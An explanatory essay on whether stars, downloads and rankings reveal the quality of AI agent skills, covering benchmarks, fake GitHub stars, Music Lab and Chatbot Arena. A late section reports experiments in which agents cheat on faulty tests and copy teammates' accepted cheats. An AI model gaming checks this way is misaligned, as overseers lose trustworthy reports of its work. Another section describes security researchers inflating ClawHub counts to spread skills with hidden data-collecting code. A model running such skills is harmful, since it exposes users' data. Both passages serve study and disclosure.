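Choosing the skill with the highest score instead of the one ranked most relevant raised the success rate by 4.35 percentage points each for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, and by 5.80 for Qwen. Each pairing had 69 runs of its first-choice skill, so these gains amount to three, three and four extra successes. Cheng and colleagues devised the method after seeing results on the same tasks, and they say it needs a test on new ones. Adopters can still apply the idea by listing the steps of a job and checking which of them a skill covers, though an install count doesn't help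 with that.

### Skills from highly starred repositories

Of the popularity signals, stars come closest to having been tested directly. In *SkillsVote*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a library of about 10,000 skills from GitHub repositories with more than 1,000 stars, after checking the skills' format and quality and removing duplicates. Before each task, a separate agent searched the library and recommended suitable skills. They measured success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 long programming tasks.

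| | No skills (%) | With the starred library (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.2 | 51.1 | 54.8 | +3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 mini | 51.7 | 55.7 | +4.0 |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 | 79.8 | 78.1 | −1.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 44.2 | −3.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 mini | 46.9 | 48.4 | +1.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 56.1 | −2.3 |

Success rose in three cases and fell in three, for an average change of 0.3 points. It fell on both benchmarks for GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested. But the test had no matching library from repositories with few stars, so it can't show whether stars are a useful guide.

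Liu, Yang and colleagues warn that a popular skill may not run in a given environment or may lack files it needs. They report better results for skills that their own system wrote from records of earlier tasks. Those skills raised all three models' scores on Terminal-Bench by 1.4 to 7.8 points. Several of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company behind SkillsVote, so the gains need independent confirmation.

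### Scores for how a skill is written

Grading a skill's text takes much less effort than running it, so some analyses of popularity measure how well skills are written instead of whether they succeed. *I read 47,094 ClawHub skills so your agent doesn’t have to* applied twelve automatic rules to the descriptions in an archive of ClawHub. The median score was 79 out of 100 for the whole archive, 81 for a group of 97 of the most downloaded skills, and 83 for the 4,923 skills that a curated list recommends. The mean score of the most downloaded skills was only half a point higher than that of the whole archive.

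The rules are crude. One is meant to check that a description explains what the skill gives back, but any description with a word such as "result", "output" or "including" passes. The author, who also wrote the scoring tool, then had a Gemini model grade the 97 popular skills more strictly, and 81 of them lost marks. We can learn little about popularity from this, because Gemini did not grade any less popular skills for comparison. It often marked skills down for lacking a formal list of parameters, which SKILL.md files rarely include.

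Some skills from the most starred repositories also have writing defects. *From Anatomy to Smells* studied how such skills depart from recommended practice and how these departures changed over time. Cheng and colleagues point out that such research doesn't test whether skills that follow the recommended practices do better on the same tasks.

A well-written skill may not be useful. The GitHub workflow skill had complete, concrete templates, which a reviewer could easily have counted in its favour, but copying one of them made the agent fail. Better descriptions should at least help an agent recognise when to open a skill. When Liu, Ji and colleagues tried to improve the retrieved skills without reference to a particular task, success rates changed by −1.0 to +4.9 points.

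### Downloads, installs and use

Download counts can also differ from install counts even when no one has tried to inflate them. The top-ranked skill in the ClawHub analysis had 158,231 downloads but only 3,445 recorded installs, about 46 downloads per install, and neither count measures continued use.

Some skills spread without anyone choosing them individually. *Skill Constellations* (2026) traced copying between GitHub repositories and found that whole catalogues or bundles are copied far more often than single skills. A useless skill in a good collection can therefore be copied as often as the useful ones. In the Price equation, this weakens the covariance between a skill's growth and its quality, even if users choose collections well.

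A single popularity count also can't reflect differences between agents. Suppose each pairing's measured gain from a skill is the sum of a part that all pairings share and a part of its own. If the gains of two pairings have a correlation of ρ, a perfect measure of the shared part would have a correlation of only √ρ with the gain in either one. In Han and colleagues' data, the correlations between pairings ranged from −0.11 to 0.21. At the highest of these, a count that tracked the shared part perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.46 with the measured gain for any one pairing. Part of this limit comes from noise, since each agent attempted each task only once per condition. More runs might show that skills carry over between pairings better than these figures suggest.

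Destefanis and colleagues list the relation between a skill's quality and its number of copies as an open question. Cheng and colleagues' public data could provide a first answer for downloads. The data include measured success rates for up to 115 marketplace skills, five for each of 23 tasks. Comparing skills for the same task would show whether the more downloaded ones help more. The comparison would leave out skills with fewer than 100 downloads, which made up 43% of the complete records.

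## Popular skills for slides, posters and reports

When Han and colleagues tested skills from a marketplace leaderboard, they left out those whose output was a matter of taste. Most skills for making slides, posters and web pages fall into that group. A slide deck can become more attractive and less complete at the same time, and a pass-or-fail test can't show both changes. *OpenSkillEval* (Ying, Ai and colleagues, 2026) graded appearance and content separately for 30 skills with high download counts: six for presentations, eight for websites, four for posters, six for data charts and six for reports.

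### Tasks built backwards

Ying and colleagues wanted tasks that resembled real requests, so they started from existing material such as industry reports, research papers and award-winning websites. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 then wrote requests that could have led to such work. For a presentation, the agent received a source document, an outline of the deck and an instruction in ordinary language. For charts, the models also made up the data. A language model then discarded tasks that were inconsistent or lacked necessary information, leaving 677 tasks. Four researchers read a sample of 100 and found almost nothing wrong with the instructions.

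Ten models worked on these tasks in four scaffolds, with no skill and with a skill that the instruction told them to use.

### Separate grades for looks and content

Opus 4.6 also did most of the grading, on a scale from 1 to 5. For presentations, it graded images of single slides on their design and on how clear each slide's point was. It then graded the whole deck against the request and the source document for completeness (whether everything requested was there) and fidelity (whether the facts matched the source). Overlapping text lowered only the design grade, since text counted as complete as long as it was on the slide. A chart that came out blank counted as missing content.

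Black-and-white slides that are "readable but unappealing" get a design grade of only 2, and a slide needs some visual elements besides text to get a 4. The design grade is therefore fairly close to what this reference calls visible impressiveness.

Four researchers checked Opus's grades for 100 outputs and considered about 6% of them unreasonable. They could see each grade and the reason for it, which may have made them more likely to agree. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 outputs independently, and its grades correlated with Opus's at 0.855. Random grading errors should mostly cancel out over many decks, but a consistent bias toward certain layouts would not, and both models might share it. Opus was also one of the competitors, which is a bigger problem for comparing agents than for comparing one agent's work with and without a skill.

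A grade from 1 to 5 also can't show which facts a deck left out. *PresentBench* (2026), a test of slide-making systems, uses more than 50 separate checks per task and would be more exact, but it doesn't compare skills.

### The six presentation skills

In the table, "content" is the average of completeness and fidelity, and "overall" is the average of all four grades.

| | Design | Content | Overall |
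|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 3.20 | 4.54 | 4.04 |
| ppt-master | 3.91 | 4.42 | 4.27 |
| anthropics-pptx | 3.65 | 4.46 | 4.20 |
| minimax-pptx | 3.47 | 4.40 | 4.09 |
| powerpoint-pptx | 3.25 | 4.47 | 4.03 |
| pptx-manipulation | 3.29 | 4.43 | 4.02 |
| frontend-slides | 3.52 | 4.24 | 3.96 |

All six skills raised the design grade and all six lowered the content grade. The overall grade rose for three and fell for three.

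Most of the content losses are small. A deck drops from 5 to 4 on completeness for an omission such as one missing data point. The loss of 0.12 with ppt-master is equivalent to about one deck in four dropping a single point on either completeness or fidelity. The loss with frontend-slides is equivalent to six decks in ten doing so.

Whether these skills are worth using depends on how much the user values design relative to content. Judged on those two alone, ppt-master improves a deck unless the user values a point of content about six times as much as a point of design. With frontend-slides, the gain in design and the loss in content are nearly equal, so anyone who cares even slightly more about content would do better without it.

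The table leaves out the grade for how clearly each slide makes its point, but we can work it out from the overall grade. It rose from about 3.9 without a skill to about 4.3 with ppt-master. The ppt-master decks therefore improved in more than appearance, since they convey their content more clearly, although they omit slightly more.

The starting grades may account for some of the pattern. Without a skill, the decks were 1.8 points below the maximum on design and less than half a point below it on content, so skills had far more room to improve design. All six skills were also compared with the same baseline decks. If those decks happened to score a little high on content, every skill would appear to lower content grades. That could explain a loss of 0.07, but it is a poor explanation for frontend-slides, whose loss is more than twice that of any other skill.

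Ying and colleagues credit the design gains mainly to the material packaged with each skill. For example, ppt-master comes with 101 page layouts, 33 chart templates and 640 icons. Kimi K2.6's overall grade rose from about 3.9 to 4.3 with this skill, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from about 3.7 to 4.3, close to what Claude Opus achieved with no skill.

### How a tidy slide loses content

The instructions in frontend-slides limit how much a slide can hold. In an earlier version, skills.sh's *frontend slides*, an ordinary slide may have one heading with either four to six bullet points or two paragraphs. A grid may have up to six cards, and a code slide may have eight to ten lines. If the content doesn't fit, the agent must split it over several slides or reduce it.

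Suppose the shop's developer asks for a six-slide summary of the year, and one slide has to list sales for nine product lines. The agent can add a seventh slide or leave out three of the lines. Ying and colleagues found that limits like these almost inevitably led to omissions when the source material was dense.

Her audience will see clean, readable slides. They could notice that three product lines are missing only if they already knew there were nine. Everyone can see when a slide is crowded, but only a careful reader would give it credit for being complete.

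Limits on density are still good advice for many talks. Penn State recommends no more than about seven lines per slide and seven words per line, or better still, one main idea per slide, with the detail in speech, notes or handouts. Opus graded images of the slides, so a deck that moved its detail into the speaker notes would have lost marks for completeness even if the presenter had everything she needed. The study therefore probably overstates the harm of leaving detail off slides that accompany a talk, but the omissions are a real loss in a deck that people will read on their own.

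The test also put frontend-slides at a disadvantage because the skill makes presentations that run in a web browser, while the tasks required PowerPoint files. This mismatch may explain some of its low score.

### Posters and websites

The results for posters and websites were more mixed. Only one of the four poster skills, visualize, improved the design grade, from 3.56 to 3.93. Another left it unchanged and two lowered it. The worst was paper-poster, which uses LaTeX, a typesetting system for academic documents. It lowered the grade to 2.88, even though it includes 256 lines of design advice.

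Four of the eight website skills raised the design grade and four lowered it, mostly by less than a tenth of a point. Models already made fairly good websites without a skill, with a design grade of 4.32.

Content grades for posters fell slightly with each of the four skills. On websites, links, interactive parts and required information worked less often in an agent's tests with each of the eight skills, although the largest drop was only from about 98% to 95%. Across slides, posters and websites, all 18 skills did worse than no skill on content or function, while 11 improved design. The 18 results aren't independent, because they share three baselines, and many of the differences are tiny. But if the skills had no effect on content, we would expect some of the differences to go the other way.

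Popular design skills can also make different people's work look alike. Ying and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct styles in a set of outputs. All four poster skills reduced it. Among the presentation skills, frontend-slides reduced it most, although its author promises that every presentation will feel custom-made (skills.sh, *frontend-slides*, 2026). You can't see this in a single demonstration, because one deck can look distinctive even if everyone else using the skill gets a similar one.

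### Charts and reports

Skills hardly affected the overall grades for charts and reports, with an average gain of less than 0.04. These are the tasks closest to the developer's sales dashboard. Models without skills could already plot data accurately. They had more trouble finding the important relationship in the data and making it clear, and most of the skills gave help with software rather than analysis.

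All ten models got higher grades for the visual quality of their reports than for writing and depth of analysis. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the widest gaps, with 3.99 for visual quality and 2.82 for writing and analysis. Its figures usually matched the data, but a report can have accurate figures and little analysis of what they mean. The two grades have different criteria, so the size of the gap isn't exact. Ying and colleagues also read the reports and found many claims with no test of whether a difference could be due to chance.

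### The cost of using a skill

Runs with a skill used about three to five times as many tokens, the units of text providers usually charge for, as runs without one. This is partly because the agent reads the skill's material and partly because it does extra work. With paper-poster, for example, the agent builds the poster, checks it against a list of rules and revises it, which often took Claude models more than ten additional steps.

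More tokens often went with higher grades, so some of the gains may come from extra revision rather than from the skill's design knowledge. A user could get some of that benefit by asking the agent to check and fix its slides. The study compared agents using skills with an agent working normally, but didn't test an agent given the same budget to improve its own work without a skill.

### Skills that the agent never opened

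Ying and colleagues told agents to use the skill because many otherwise ignored it. In a preliminary test, they installed each skill in the usual folder and gave the agents ordinary instructions. The agents opened SKILL.md in about 48% of runs on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in about 20%. When the instructions explicitly told agents to use the skill, the average rose to 94%.

Even then, agents skipped some of the skill's steps and occasionally contradicted them. Opus still opened fewer than half of the skills for charts and reports, compared with more than 95% of those for presentations. The presentation grades are therefore a reasonable test of what happens when an agent reads the skill. The gains on charts and reports may have been negligible partly because Opus, one of the strongest models, didn't open most of those skills.

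Other tests have found the same problem. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes a skill containing documentation for Next.js, the company's web framework. The agent did not open the skill in 56% of cases, and the agent's pass rate was 53% with or without it. Adding an instruction to explore the project and then use the skill raised the pass rate to 79%. Vercel runs a skill directory, so it had little reason to make skills look bad.

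How often an agent opens a skill depends very much on the model and scaffold. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 83 skills for finding security flaws in programs that run on blockchains. Of seven model and scaffold pairings, only GPT-5.5 in Codex used skills in every audit.

Some skills also lack a description to help the model choose them. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that this was true of 26.4% of skills sampled from public GitHub repositories. They have planned 20,400 trials to find out what makes agents open a relevant skill. Agents are also more likely to miss a skill when a job needs several. If an agent opens each of four skills 60% of the time, independently, it will open all four only about 13% of the time.

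A user who looks only at the finished work can easily credit a skill that played no part in it. Suppose reading a skill raises the chance of a good deck from 60% to 70%, and the agent reads it 48% of the time. When a good deck appears, the chance that the agent read the skill is only 52%. If the agent reads it 20% of the time, as Opus did, the chance is 23%, so more than three quarters of the good decks that users might cite when recommending the skill would have come from runs that never opened it.

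A small experiment in *mimeo* (2026) shows that a user may be unable to tell from an agent's answers whether it used a skill. The skills were profiles of four AI researchers, compiled from their public work. Agents opened the installed profile in five of 16 runs, yet they covered 97.9% of the points the tasks called for, compared with 95.7% when the profile was always in context.

Users can check whether an agent opened a skill, because the record of its run normally lists the files it opened. They can also name the skill in the request. But an agent that opens a skill may still use it badly. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of cases with a skill.

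### Why these skills have so many users

Popular presentation skills improve appearance most, but this doesn't show that people choose them for that reason, because Ying and colleagues tested no unpopular skills. People who write presentation skills mostly write about design, so a skill that nobody had downloaded might raise the design grade and lower the content grade just as much. If so, the pattern would come from what skill writers choose to write about rather than what users choose to copy.

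Some very popular skills also differ widely in their effect on the overall grade. The frontend-slides repository had about 26,700 GitHub stars in August 2026, and ppt-master had 23,331 in June, according to ecosyste.ms' *PPT Master*. One lowered the grade, and the other raised it more than any other presentation skill did. A newcomer could not have told from their stars which made better decks, though two skills are too few to establish a trend.

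Some evidence suggests that people prefer finished work made with skills. In *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026), raters compared 40 pairs of outputs without knowing which output in each pair came from an agent with skills. Excluding ties, they chose the one made with skills 85.5% of the time. The researchers built these skills themselves from tutorials and similar material, so the result is not evidence about popular skills. A single preference also doesn't show whether the raters responded to the design or the content.

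People choosing a design skill can now see more than its author's best example. The OpenSkillEval website shows 100 selected tasks, each with results from different skills and models side by side. Visitors can quickly see which deck looks best, but they would have to read the source document to find out what the deck leaves out.

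## Stars, download counts and copied choices

The presentation skills frontend-slides and ppt-master are both very popular, but only one improved slide decks overall. Users may have liked them for different reasons. A skill can also gain users because it already has some, if newcomers treat a high count as a recommendation. Its popularity could then come from early luck rather than from how well it works or how good its output looks.

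It is hard to tell from a marketplace how often this happens, because we see only one history of it. We would need to restart the marketplace several times with the same skills and see whether the same ones ranked highest each time.

### Eight histories of one market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran an experiment on how people choose music, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by bands they didn't know. Participants chose a song from a list of titles and band names, rated it while it played, and could then download it.

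The site randomly chose some participants to see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The rest saw nothing about other people's choices. The site divided those who saw download counts at random among eight separate copies of the market, called worlds. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, and each world counted only its own downloads.

The experiment measures a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group that sees no download counts. Quality here means appeal to this audience, so the experiment has no equivalent of a dashboard that looks good but has the wrong totals.

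Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference in market share between two songs, divided by twice the mean share. It is 0 when all songs are equally popular and close to 1 when one song gets nearly all the downloads. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. They ran the experiment twice. In the first run, the songs appeared in random order on a grid. In the second, people who saw counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, and inequality was greater.

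The hits also differed from world to world. A song's market share varied more between two worlds than between two random halves of the group that saw no download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Chance alone can make one of two equally good skills look like a clear favourite. In a simple model, both skills start with one download, and each newcomer picks a skill with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. Whichever skill the first newcomer picks then leads by two to one and has a two-thirds chance of gaining the next user as well. In the long run, a skill's share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%, so half the time one skill ends up with at least three times as many downloads as the other.

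People in Music Lab were less suggestible than this because they could hear the songs. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data and separated the decision to play a song from the decision to download it. Download counts affected which songs people played, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

People install a skill before they try it, whereas Music Lab participants downloaded a song after trying it. An install count therefore records the decision to try something, which is the decision that popularity influenced in Music Lab. Users might still drop a popular skill after trying it if it is poor.

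### Whether a better skill can catch up

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how the best option can recover from a bad start. Many people may choose whatever is most popular, but if enough others choose the best option, they give later users a reason to choose it too, and it may eventually become the most popular.

Whether this works depends on how people copy and how well the others judge. Suppose a fraction f of new users judge for themselves and pick the better of two skills with probability a. Everyone else copies a random earlier user. If the better skill has a share s of the users so far, its expected share of new users is

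fa + (1 − f)s

This is above s whenever s is below a, so the better skill's share rises until it reaches a, even if only a few people judge for themselves. If those few are always right, the share eventually reaches 100%. If they do only as well as the people in Planorama, who preferred the more helpful plan 52% to 56% of the time, the share settles in that range.

Catching up is much harder if copiers always take the skill at the top of the list. A better skill that starts behind then gets only the new users who choose for themselves and choose correctly. Their share is fa, and the skill can overtake only if fa is more than half. Even if users who chose for themselves were always right, more than half of new users would have to do so. If they were right 56% of the time, about nine in ten would have to.

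When people copy set-ups in proportion to how many users each already has, every set-up has the same expected growth factor. The expected covariance between growth and reliability in the Price equation is then zero, so copying alone is not expected to change mean reliability. A ranked list can make the top set-up grow faster than the rest, which raises mean reliability if that set-up is more reliable than average and lowers it if it is less reliable.

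### The supply of false stars

The early lead may also be fake. For *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) built a tool called StarScout and used it to search GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024, which include 326 million stars.

StarScout searches for two patterns. In one, an account stars a single repository, takes at most one other action there that day, and is never active again. In the other, a group of at least 50 accounts stars ten or more of the same repositories, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each repository within a 30-day period. Ordinary users seldom act together like this, but it is hard to avoid for a seller who controls many accounts and promises quick delivery.

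The tool flagged about 6.0 million stars, 4.93 million of them through the group pattern. Some went to popular projects that probably hadn't bought any, because sellers' accounts may also star well-known repositories to look normal. He and colleagues therefore kept only repositories where suspected stars made up more than 10% of all stars and where, in at least one month, more than 50 new stars were suspect and they outnumbered that month's other stars. That left 3.81 million suspected stars across 18,617 repositories.

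Nobody can check from public data whether a particular star is fake, so some of the stars StarScout flagged may be genuine. But 90% of the remaining repositories had since disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. StarScout also detected 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign that had used fake stars.

The use of fake stars grew rapidly in 2024. In July of that year, about one in six of the repositories that gained 50 or more stars showed signs of a fake-star campaign. Most of the repositories that later disappeared had names suggesting pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and He and colleagues infer that they were probably malware in disguise. Among the surviving repositories they examined, 22.6% were spam or phishing and 16.6% were AI projects, many of them start-up products or code for academic papers.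 AI projects also made up 25 of the 78 repositories with fake stars that reached GitHub's Trending page. The data predate the skill format, so they don't show how common fake stars are among skills.

Fake stars seem to attract few real ones. A 1% increase in a repository's fake stars went with a 0.07% increase in real stars the next month and 0.03% the month after. A 1% increase in real stars went with an increase about five times as large. After two months, earlier fake stars went with slightly fewer new real ones. These are correlations, and owners who buy stars may also neglect their projects, but the results give little reason to think that buying a few stars can start a lasting rise in real ones.

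### Two false favourites on ClawHub

In two demonstrations in early 2026, security researchers inflated the download counts of their own skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, published a skill called What Would Elon Do and raised its count past 4,000. According to The Stack, it reached the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before O'Reilly ended the experiment. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that the skill was advertised as a way to think like Elon Musk, but it showed users a harmless message saying it had compromised their system.

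The security company Silverfort did something similar with a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars. Its report, *Hijacking trust*, says that the skill ranked first in its category after Silverfort inflated the count, and that users' agents executed it about 3,900 times in six days, in more than 50 cities. Hidden code in the skill sent Silverfort each user's name and domain. ClawHub's developers fixed the flaw within a day of Silverfort reporting it.

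Neither demonstration had a control, such as an identical skill with an honest count. An Outlook skill could attract users without an inflated count, because many people want an agent to handle their email. Silverfort also sells security software and recommends its own plugin, ClawNet, as a remedy.

The number of executions doesn't show how many people installed the skill. Someone who uses an email skill ten times a day would execute it 60 times in six days, so 65 such people could account for the total. That would still be a lot of users for a new skill. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,502 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and found that most had 30 to 60 downloads, while fewer than 10% had more than 1,000. The inflated count probably brought in users, but the demonstration can't show how many.

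### Randomised trials that found no effect

Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, did use control groups, though they tested ordinary software rather than skills. In spring 2023, they randomly chose 100 of the 622 packages they had found that were new to PyPI, the main registry for Python software. People they knew starred all 100 on GitHub, and they bought 50 more stars for each of 25 packages. The median star count rose from 0 to about 20 for the 75 packages without purchased stars and to about 69 for the other 25.

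Shen and colleagues then tracked downloads until October and found no significant difference at any point between the packages with extra stars and the rest. The extra stars also had no detectable effect on contributions to the projects, and did not lead other people to add more stars.

In a second trial, the researchers used a script to download each of 4,823 packages 100 times and left 19,142 others alone. This raised the median count from about 20 to 100. After the script stopped, the gap between the two groups stayed at 72 to 75 downloads for four months. It should have kept growing if higher counts attracted users. The 95% confidence interval for the gap's growth was −0.1 to 0.1 downloads a day, which rules out a gain of more than about 15 downloads for the typical package over the 145 days.

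The averages are much less informative, because a few very popular packages dominate them. The confidence interval for the mean runs from a loss of 2,513 downloads a day to a gain of 4,211, so a false count could occasionally make one package popular without the trial detecting it. PyPI also puts its download records in a public database and doesn't show a total on a package's own page, so many potential users would never have seen the higher count.

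### Why the results differ

The false counts on ClawHub were much larger than those Shen and colleagues used. They raised download counts fivefold and gave packages at most a few dozen stars, while a ClawHub skill with 4,000 downloads has roughly 70 to 130 times as many as a typical one. Shen and colleagues kept the increases small for ethical reasons, but someone trying to deceive users would have no such limit. Sellers charge as little as $0.10 a star, so a repository could pass 1,000 stars, the cut-off for the SkillsVote library, for about $100.

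The inflated counts also changed where users found the skills. ClawHub places skills with more downloads higher in its search results, so even someone who ignores the numbers sees the leading skill first. Shen and colleagues chose doses too small to get a package onto GitHub's Trending page. *Informational Cascades and Software Adoption on the Internet* found that people's choices of software jumped and dropped when products changed places in a download ranking. This finding and the greater inequality in Music Lab's ranked column suggest that position may matter more than the count itself.

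Another explanation Shen and colleagues suggest is that developers judge packages more carefully than teenagers judge songs. A bad package can break a project, and developers can read a package's documentation and see how actively people maintain it. An experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, which *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes, offers some support. They randomly gave a false upvote to some of more than 100,000 comments on a discussion website, and readers became more likely to upvote those comments. According to Shen and colleagues, this effect was absent for posts about information technology.

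Careful reading may not protect people who choose skills. The shop's developer could read a SKILL.md file in a few minutes, but O'Reilly told The Stack that a file can look innocent and that what matters is how the agent interprets it. A file can also look reliable when it isn't, as Planorama showed for plans that people had read in full.

The ClawHub demonstrations and the Python trials differed in the size of the boost, in ranking and in how easily users could judge the software, so comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered. A marketplace could find out by randomly varying a skill's displayed count and its place in the results separately. Until one does, the fairest reading is that a modest boost to a count has little effect on careful adopters, while a boost large enough to put a skill first may have a large effect.

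### Copying from other repositories

Many skills spread without a marketplace. Destefanis and colleagues note that the format has no central registry or package manager, so developers copy skill folders from one repository to another. Within nine months of the format's release, about half of the skill files the researchers collected were exact copies.

*Skill Constellations* used the dated history of these files to reconstruct who had each skill first. One skill, web-design-guidelines, reached 972 adopters through 12 generations of copying. Stars hardly predicted which repositories others would copy from. Using data from before April 2026, a ranking of repositories by past copies identified four times as many later copies as a ranking by stars.

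Repositories that were already widely copied also tended to extend their lead. In the study's model, developers copying a bundle of skills were about three times as likely to choose a source with twice as many past copies as an otherwise similar one, a more than proportional advantage like that of the ranked list in the earlier example. Individual skills grew less than proportionally to their number of existing adopters, so an early lead mattered less.

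GitHub doesn't display the number of past copies, so people can't have been reacting to it as they might to a download count. They may come across widely copied catalogues more often, or those catalogues may be better, which the study didn't test. The study's reconstruction of where developers copied skills from also often identifies a large catalogue when the real source was smaller. Where an installation tool had recorded the real source, the reconstruction matched it only 26.7% of the time. The study's figures are therefore better evidence of which repositories hold widely shared skills early than of where each developer got them.

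Popular projects may attract people who fix their faults, but the fixes seldom reach existing copies. Only 20.9% of skill copies incorporated a later edit to the source. If the dashboard skill's author corrected the refund totals, most people who had copied the folder would probably keep the old version.

### Agents as adopters

Agents that choose their own skills may rely on counts more than people do. Silverfort asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks, and it picked the one with the inflated count. The agent explained that this skill had the highest score, which depends partly on downloads and partly on how well the skill's text matches the request. Silverfort doesn't report repeating the test with the real count, so the agent might have picked the same skill without the inflation. Shen and colleagues propose a better test that gives agents the same choice of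 packages many times and varies only the stars and downloads.

The evidence that agents copy one another's work is stronger. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it and an agent could pass every test only by cheating. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete a task. Agents in teams could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, where any code that had passed was automatically labeled "accepted".

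When agents using the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the file, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work. Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats in the file for three models. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated.

| | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
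| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

The high starting figure for gpt-5.6-luna is probably due to a sentence telling agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. In another experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. However, agents don't always copy cheats they see. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

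Agents seem to copy a cheat both because they can infer from the label that it is allowed and because they can learn from the code how to pass. When the file noted that an audit had later overturned the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But when Vaid removed the labels and left the explanation of how acceptance worked, 74 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, down from 81 with the labels. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

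Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Agents saw the code of six neighbours, this time with no labels. Where the planted honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

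These agents were copying solutions rather than choosing skills, and honest work could never pass, which is rare in ordinary programming. But the experiments show that when work can pass a check without meeting the requirements, agents that learn from a shared record may spread whatever passes.

Warnings worked best before a cheat had gained approval. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted. *Informational Cascades and Software Adoption on the Internet* found a similar limit among people: user reviews had no effect on adoption of the most popular product. A user who discovers the wrong refund totals may therefore do more good by reporting them while the dashboard skill is still obscure than after it tops the list.

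## Chatbot Arena and votes by users

On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing AI models, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The visitor doesn't see each model's name, its publisher or how many people have chosen it already, whereas a skill marketplace shows all three for each skill. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names right after the vote, and votes cast once the names are known don't count towards the ranking.

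The site began in May 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, which has been named Arena since January 2026. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, which it describes as the world's largest set of human preferences for evaluating AI. Voters may check an answer before they choose but don't have to, so the votes are also the largest record of what people pick when they judge mainly by looking. Arena ranks models rather than prompts or skills, so its results apply to configurations only by analogy.

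### From votes to ratings

If Arena ranked models by their share of votes won, a model that happened to face weak opponents would look too good. It uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method for paired comparisons that works much like chess ratings. Each AI model has a rating R, and the probability that a voter prefers model A's answer to model B's is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

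Chatbot Arena calculates the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes. Two models that have never been paired with each other can still be compared through other models that both have been paired with.

In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the text ranking with 1507 points and Qwen3.8-Max was 22nd with 1480, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. With a 27-point difference, voters would prefer the top model's answer to the 22nd model's only 54% of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(−27/400)) = 0.54). When ratings are this close, anything that slightly sways voters can move a model many places.

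### How much length and formatting count

In 2024, the small, cheap model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high, and Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. The site's operators, then known as LMSYS, suspected that voters were responding to style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) measured how the two answers in each vote differed in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. It then estimated the effects of these differences together with the models' ratings. The effects can be separated because the difference in length between two models' answers varies from vote to vote, so the votes show how each model does when it writes more or less than its rival.

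The length measure is the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum, rescaled so that its effect can be compared with those of the other measures. Twenty extra tokens therefore matter little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1020 = 0.02), but a lot between answers of 20 and 40 (20/60 = 0.33).

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally rated model's answer wins 1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)) = 56% of votes. This equals a lead of about 43 rating points, more than the gap between first and 22nd place in September 2026, although the effect may have changed since 2024.

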